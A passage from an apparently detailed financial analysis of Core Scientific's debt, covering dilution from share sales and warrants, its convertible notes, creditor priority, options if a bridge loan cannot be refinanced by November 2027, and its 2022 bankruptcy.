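That is a quarter of the 322.2 million shares outstanding. An investor who owned 1% of the company before the sale would own about 0.8% after it. If the shares sold at a fair price, the investor's stake would hold its value that day, because the company would have $925 million more in cash. But the new shareholders would be entitled to a fifth of whatever the AMD buildings later earned.

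The loan costs shareholders much less if bonds replace it. Interest and fees for the full 364 days come to about $92.5 million, the value of 8.1 million shares, or 2.5% of the company. Repaying after 90 days would cost the equivalent of less than 1% of the company. If Core Scientific sells shares to repay the loan, its shareholders will bear both the cost of the loan and the dilution.

The dilution would also depend heavily on the share price at the time:

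| Sale price | New shares needed for $925 million | Increase in share count | Part left to existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30.46 (one-year high) | 30.4 million | 9% | 91% |
| $15.00 | 61.7 million | 19% | 84% |
| $11.36 (27 November close) | 81.4 million | 25% | 80% |
| $9.96 (25 November low) | 92.9 million | 29% | 78% |
| $7.00 | 132.1 million | 41% | 71% |

These figures are slightly optimistic. Buyers of a large block of new shares usually want a discount, and the underwriters take a fee.

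### How new shares back up the loan

The March bridge had a similar repayment clause, which also covered insurance payouts, damages for construction delays and the fees Core Scientific earned for managing construction.

Lenders can't use a clause like this to force a share sale, but it stops the company from selling shares to pay for more building while the loan is outstanding, unless an exception applies. It also gives the banks a second source of repayment if bond sales don't repay the loan. At the 27 November price, the company's shares were worth $3.66 billion, about four times what it had borrowed. That may be one reason the lenders set a minimum market value for further draws.

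This protection would probably weaken when the banks needed it. If investors refused to buy the bonds, the share price would likely fall too, and the company would have to sell many more shares to raise the same money.

### Shares the company may have to issue anyway

Core Scientific will probably issue more shares in the next seven weeks than it would have sold to raise the $925 million, because a set of warrants lets holders buy shares at $6.81 each until 23 January 2027. According to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2025, 96.7 million of these warrants remained at the end of that year.

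Most of these warrants must still be outstanding. The company's share count rose by only 6.9 million between late February and November 2026, so even if all the new shares came from these warrants, roughly 90 million would remain. The third-quarter warrant gain of more than $1 billion also makes sense only if tens of millions were outstanding.

With the shares at $11.36, a holder who lets a warrant lapse gives up $4.55. Nearly all holders should therefore use or sell their warrants before the deadline, unless the share price falls by 40% first. If holders used all 96.7 million, they would pay the company:

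96,700,000 × $6.81 = $658.5 million

Using 90 million would bring in about $613 million. Either sum would greatly help Core Scientific finance $6 billion of buildings, and would arrive at about the time the company hopes to sell its bonds.

It is unclear whether Core Scientific would have to use this money to repay the bridge lenders. Loan agreements often exempt cash from warrants that existed at signing. If this agreement has no such exemption, the warrant cash could repay about two-thirds of the $925 million in January. If it does, the company could spend the cash on construction or keep it in reserve.

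In either case, the number of shares could rise by up to 30%, diluting existing shareholders. Core Scientific agreed to the terms for these shares in January 2024, so the new loan did not cause the dilution, and the share price probably already reflects most of it. But the company may receive more than $600 million for the new shares in January, so it would be misleading to say the expansion is being funded without them.

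Core Scientific's large number of warrants could help it meet the lenders' $3 billion market-value test. If the lenders count every warrant as a share, the share price could fall to about $7 before the company failed the test.

#### The convertible notes

Core Scientific also has two issues of convertible notes, which are bonds that holders can exchange for a fixed number of shares. It sold both in 2024, when it could borrow very cheaply. The buyers fully exercised their options to buy an extra $135 million of notes, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Announces $625 Million Convertible Senior Notes* (2024).

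The first issue is $460 million of 3% notes due in September 2029. Each $1,000 note converts into 90.9256 shares, or $11.00 a share, just below the 27 November price. The second is $625 million of notes due in June 2031, which pay no interest and convert at about $22.49, nearly twice the November price. Both issues were fully outstanding at the end of 2025. The share count has risen too little since then for holders to have converted much of either.

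The table shows the most shares each source could add, based on counts from the end of 2025. Core Scientific also had 19.6 million unvested share awards for employees, some of which depend on performance.

| Source | Possible new shares | Share of the 322.2 million outstanding | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants at $6.81 | 96.7 million | 30% | Up to $658.5 million in cash |
| Warrants at one cent | 8.1 million | 3% | Almost nothing |
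| 3% convertibles due 2029 | 41.8 million | 13% | $460 million less debt |
| Zero-interest convertibles due 2031 | 27.8 million | 9% | $625 million less debt |
| Employee awards | 19.6 million | 6% | Employees' work |
| **Total** | **194.0 million** | **60%** | |

The full 60% is unlikely near the current share price, because holders of the zero-interest notes would give up $1,000 of debt for about $505 of shares. Core Scientific can also settle conversions of either issue in cash, which would avoid the dilution but use up money it needs for building.

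The zero-interest notes are a more immediate debt problem. Their holders can make the company buy them back at face value on 15 December 2027, and they will have little reason to wait until 2031 for the same $1,000 unless the shares have roughly doubled. The November bridge falls due 23 days earlier. If Core Scientific still owed the $925 million then, it would need about $1.55 billion within those 23 days to repay both.

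So unless the company finds the $625 million elsewhere, the project bonds will have to raise enough to repay the banks, finish the AMD buildings and leave some money for the parent.

### Who is paid before shareholders

Shareholders receive whatever is left after every lender has been repaid, and Core Scientific has never paid a dividend. At the end of November its main debts came to about $5.3 billion, compared with shares worth $3.7 billion.

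| Creditors | Amount owed | Who owes it | What they can claim first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of the 2031 notes | $3.3 billion | Finance I and its five subsidiaries | The CoreWeave buildings and the shares of Finance I |
| November bridge lenders | $925 million | Finance II and Finance III, with a parent guarantee | The assets pledged for the loan |
| August lenders | Up to $600 million if fully used | Parent company | Substantially all assets of the parent and its guarantors |
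| Holders of the convertibles | $1.085 billion | Parent company | No particular assets |

The order of repayment depends on both the collateral and which company owes the debt. The parent owns Finance I, but it can take money out only after Finance I has met its obligations to its creditors. Holders of the parent's convertibles therefore come after holders of the 2031 notes for anything the CoreWeave buildings earn or fetch in a sale. The convertibles are called senior notes, but "senior" describes their rank among the parent's own debts and gives them no claim on a subsidiary's buildings.

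If CoreWeave failed and the finished buildings sold for $3.0 billion, holders of the 2031 notes would lose $300 million because the parent doesn't guarantee those notes. If the bridge lenders seized the unfinished AMD projects and sold them for $600 million, they would still be owed $325 million, which they could demand from the parent under its guarantee. That claim would come ahead of shareholders and rank at least equally with the convertibles.

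Although the bridge loan is less than a third as large as the 2031 notes, it is riskier for shareholders than its size suggests because a loss on it can spread to the rest of the company.

The 2031 notes could still cost the parent money through its promise to finish the CoreWeave buildings. Core Scientific also warns in its annual report that failing to buy back the convertibles when required would be a default and could make other debts due immediately.

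### The choices if no bonds are sold by 22 November 2027

Core Scientific will probably have spent too much of its cash to repay the bridge loan with it, although that would be the simplest way. The company had $1.82 billion in cash and bitcoin at the end of June, according to its second-quarter results. It spent $797.5 million on property, equipment and land that quarter, although CoreWeave pays for much of the work on its own buildings. Another two or three quarters like that would use up the $1.82 billion, even before the $444.3 million purchase of Polaris.

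That leaves five main choices, which the company could combine:

| Choice | Likely cost | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month extension | About $42 million in interest, plus perhaps $5 million to $9 million in fees | A filing that announces an amended loan |
| A dearer loan | $111 million to $139 million a year at 12% to 15%, plus fees | Press reports of talks with private lenders |
| Asset sales | The future income from the sites sold | Reports that the company is looking for a buyer |
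| New shares | 81 million shares at $11.36 | A prospectus, possibly on the day of the sale |
| Default | Up to everything shareholders own | A warning in the accounts, or talks with creditors |

#### An extension or a dearer loan

An extension would be the easiest choice if a bond sale were close. The banks would gain little by seizing half-built data centers when they could wait a few months and be repaid in full. The estimate in the table assumes the loan's final rate of about 8.95% and a fee of 0.5% to 1%. The banks could also ask for a higher margin, and each extra percentage point would cost about $4.7 million over six months. Each lender normally has to agree to extend its own part of the loan, so one reluctant bank might have to be repaid or replaced.

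If the banks refused, Core Scientific could turn to private credit funds, which lend to companies that banks and bond investors avoid. EconoTimes reported a 15% yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October, which is a reasonable upper guess for the rate. A loan at 12% to 15% would cost $28 million to $56 million a year more than the bridge loan at its final rate. Such lenders sometimes also ask for warrants, so a loan meant to avoid dilution could still dilute shareholders.

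#### Selling sites

If Core Scientific sold its recent purchases, Polaris and the Hunt County site, for what they cost, it would raise $677 million, or 73% of the $925 million. A buyer who knew about the deadline would probably offer less.

The company would also lose sites it needs. AMD has leased space in Hunt County, and its second building at Muskogee will need part of the Polaris power. The rest of that power, about 317 megawatts, would be worth around $320 million at the purchase price. To sell it, the company would have to find a buyer willing to share the site and get the utility to agree.

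Core Scientific could also sell itself. Under terms it agreed to in May, a buyer would have to offer holders of the 2031 notes 101% of face value, or $3.33 billion. Most would accept, since the notes were trading near 93 cents on the dollar in November. Holders of the convertibles could usually demand their $1.085 billion back too, so a buyer would need about $4.4 billion before paying shareholders anything or dealing with the bridge loan. A large technology company could manage that, but another data center developer would find it difficult.

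#### Selling shares

Core Scientific could sell shares quickly. Its charter allows 10 billion shares, so it has plenty left to issue. At the start of 2026 it qualified as a well-known seasoned issuer, which lets large US companies register and sell shares with almost no notice. Shareholders might not learn of the sale until the company announced the price that evening.

Covering both the bridge and the zero-interest convertibles would take 136 million new shares sold at $11.36, increasing the share count by 42%. A sale that large could also reduce the company's tax relief from past losses. It had $727.8 million of past federal tax losses at the end of 2025, which could save it up to $153 million at the 21% tax rate. US law limits the use of such losses when large shareholders' combined stake grows by more than 50 percentage points within three years. One share sale probably wouldn't reach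 that threshold, but it would count towards it, as would the January warrants.

#### Default

In a default, the bridge lenders could seize the pledged projects and demand payment from the parent under its guarantee. More likely, the company would ask for time to negotiate, and it might file for bankruptcy to stop creditors from taking assets during the talks.

Warnings should come long before then. Core Scientific will probably publish its 2026 accounts around the beginning of March 2027. For those accounts, management must consider whether the company can pay its debts over the following year, including the bridge loan when it falls due and the convertible buyback in December. If the company hasn't sold bonds or arranged other financing by that point, it may have to disclose substantial doubt about its ability to continue in business. That disclosure would make the bonds harder to sell,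 though it would not prove that default was likely.

Late financial statements would also be a bad sign. In its last annual report, Core Scientific corrected its results for 2024 and most of 2025 because it had overstated the value of assets it planned to demolish. It also reported a serious weakness in its financial controls. Investors will want to know that the company has fixed this weakness before they lend it several billion dollars.

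An extension seems the most likely outcome if the bonds are late but AMD's buildings are on schedule. The warrant money could pay off part of the loan and make the banks more willing to wait for the rest. The company is more likely to issue new shares if it also has to find $625 million for the convertibles, since the banks would not want their borrower's parent to run out of cash three weeks after they agreed to an extension.

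### The 2022 bankruptcy

Core Scientific has failed to repay its lenders before. It went public by merging with a blank-check company, a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business, in a deal worth $4.3 billion. It had borrowed heavily to expand its bitcoin mining, through convertible notes and loans to buy machines. Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value in 2022, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 21 December that year.

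Holders of Core Scientific's old convertible notes did fairly well in its bankruptcy. When the company emerged on 23 January 2024, it cancelled those notes and gave the holders $150 million of secured notes, $260 million of new secured convertibles and 51.8 million shares. It also agreed to make up some of the difference if the shares were worth less than $260 million in total, or about $5.02 each.

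Core Scientific did not have to pay at the first test in January 2025, because the shares were worth more than the threshold. By then the new convertibles had turned into shares, and the company had repaid the secured notes in full. Holders who kept all 51.8 million shares would have held stock worth $588 million at the 27 November 2026 price.

One equipment lender, NYDIG, took back the mining machines that secured its loan. Core Scientific recorded a gain of $20.8 million on that settlement, which suggests NYDIG accepted machines worth considerably less than it was owed.

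Shareholders fared worse. The company cancelled all its old shares and gave their owners some of the new stock and the warrants. The $6.81 warrants that expire in January are left over from that settlement. Bankruptcy costs, including professional fees, came to about $114 million over 2023 and 2024, and shareholders might otherwise have kept an interest in that money. The new company began with 176.3 million shares and now has 322.2 million, so the stake of someone who held the same number throughout is now a little over half its original size.

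Investors also sued the backers of the original merger, arguing that insiders stood to profit even if public shareholders lost everything. The backers agreed to settle for $14.75 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Core Scientific Blank-Check Deal Backers Settle Court Challenge* (2025). That is about 0.3% of the merger's value.

#### Why rent is safer than mining income

A bitcoin miner has no customer who has promised to buy its output at a fixed price, so its income falls when the price of bitcoin does. About every four years, the network also halves the number of new coins it awards for each block of transactions, but miners' electricity bills don't fall to match. The last halving, in April 2024, cut the reward from 6.25 bitcoin to 3.125.

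CoreWeave, by contrast, must pay for the space it has leased whether or not it uses it. At the end of 2025, its minimum payments under contracts it could not cancel were about $9.9 billion, of which $8.2 billion was for buildings that had not yet opened. Core Scientific could never have offered lenders comparable guaranteed income as a miner, and these contracts explain how it can now carry so much more debt. The company left bankruptcy with up to $490 million of new loans and notes, less than a tenth of what it owes today.

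A contract's value still depends on the customer's ability to pay. Core Scientific also had contracts in 2022, to host other companies' mining machines, and shareholders later alleged in court that it had failed to warn them that some of those customers had broken their agreements. CoreWeave is a far larger business, but investors seemed to doubt its ability to pay, judging by its bond prices in the autumn.

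AMD's first buildings may open only a few months before the November bridge loan falls due, so if the bonds are late, Core Scientific will have to negotiate with its lenders while it still relies mainly on CoreWeave for rent.
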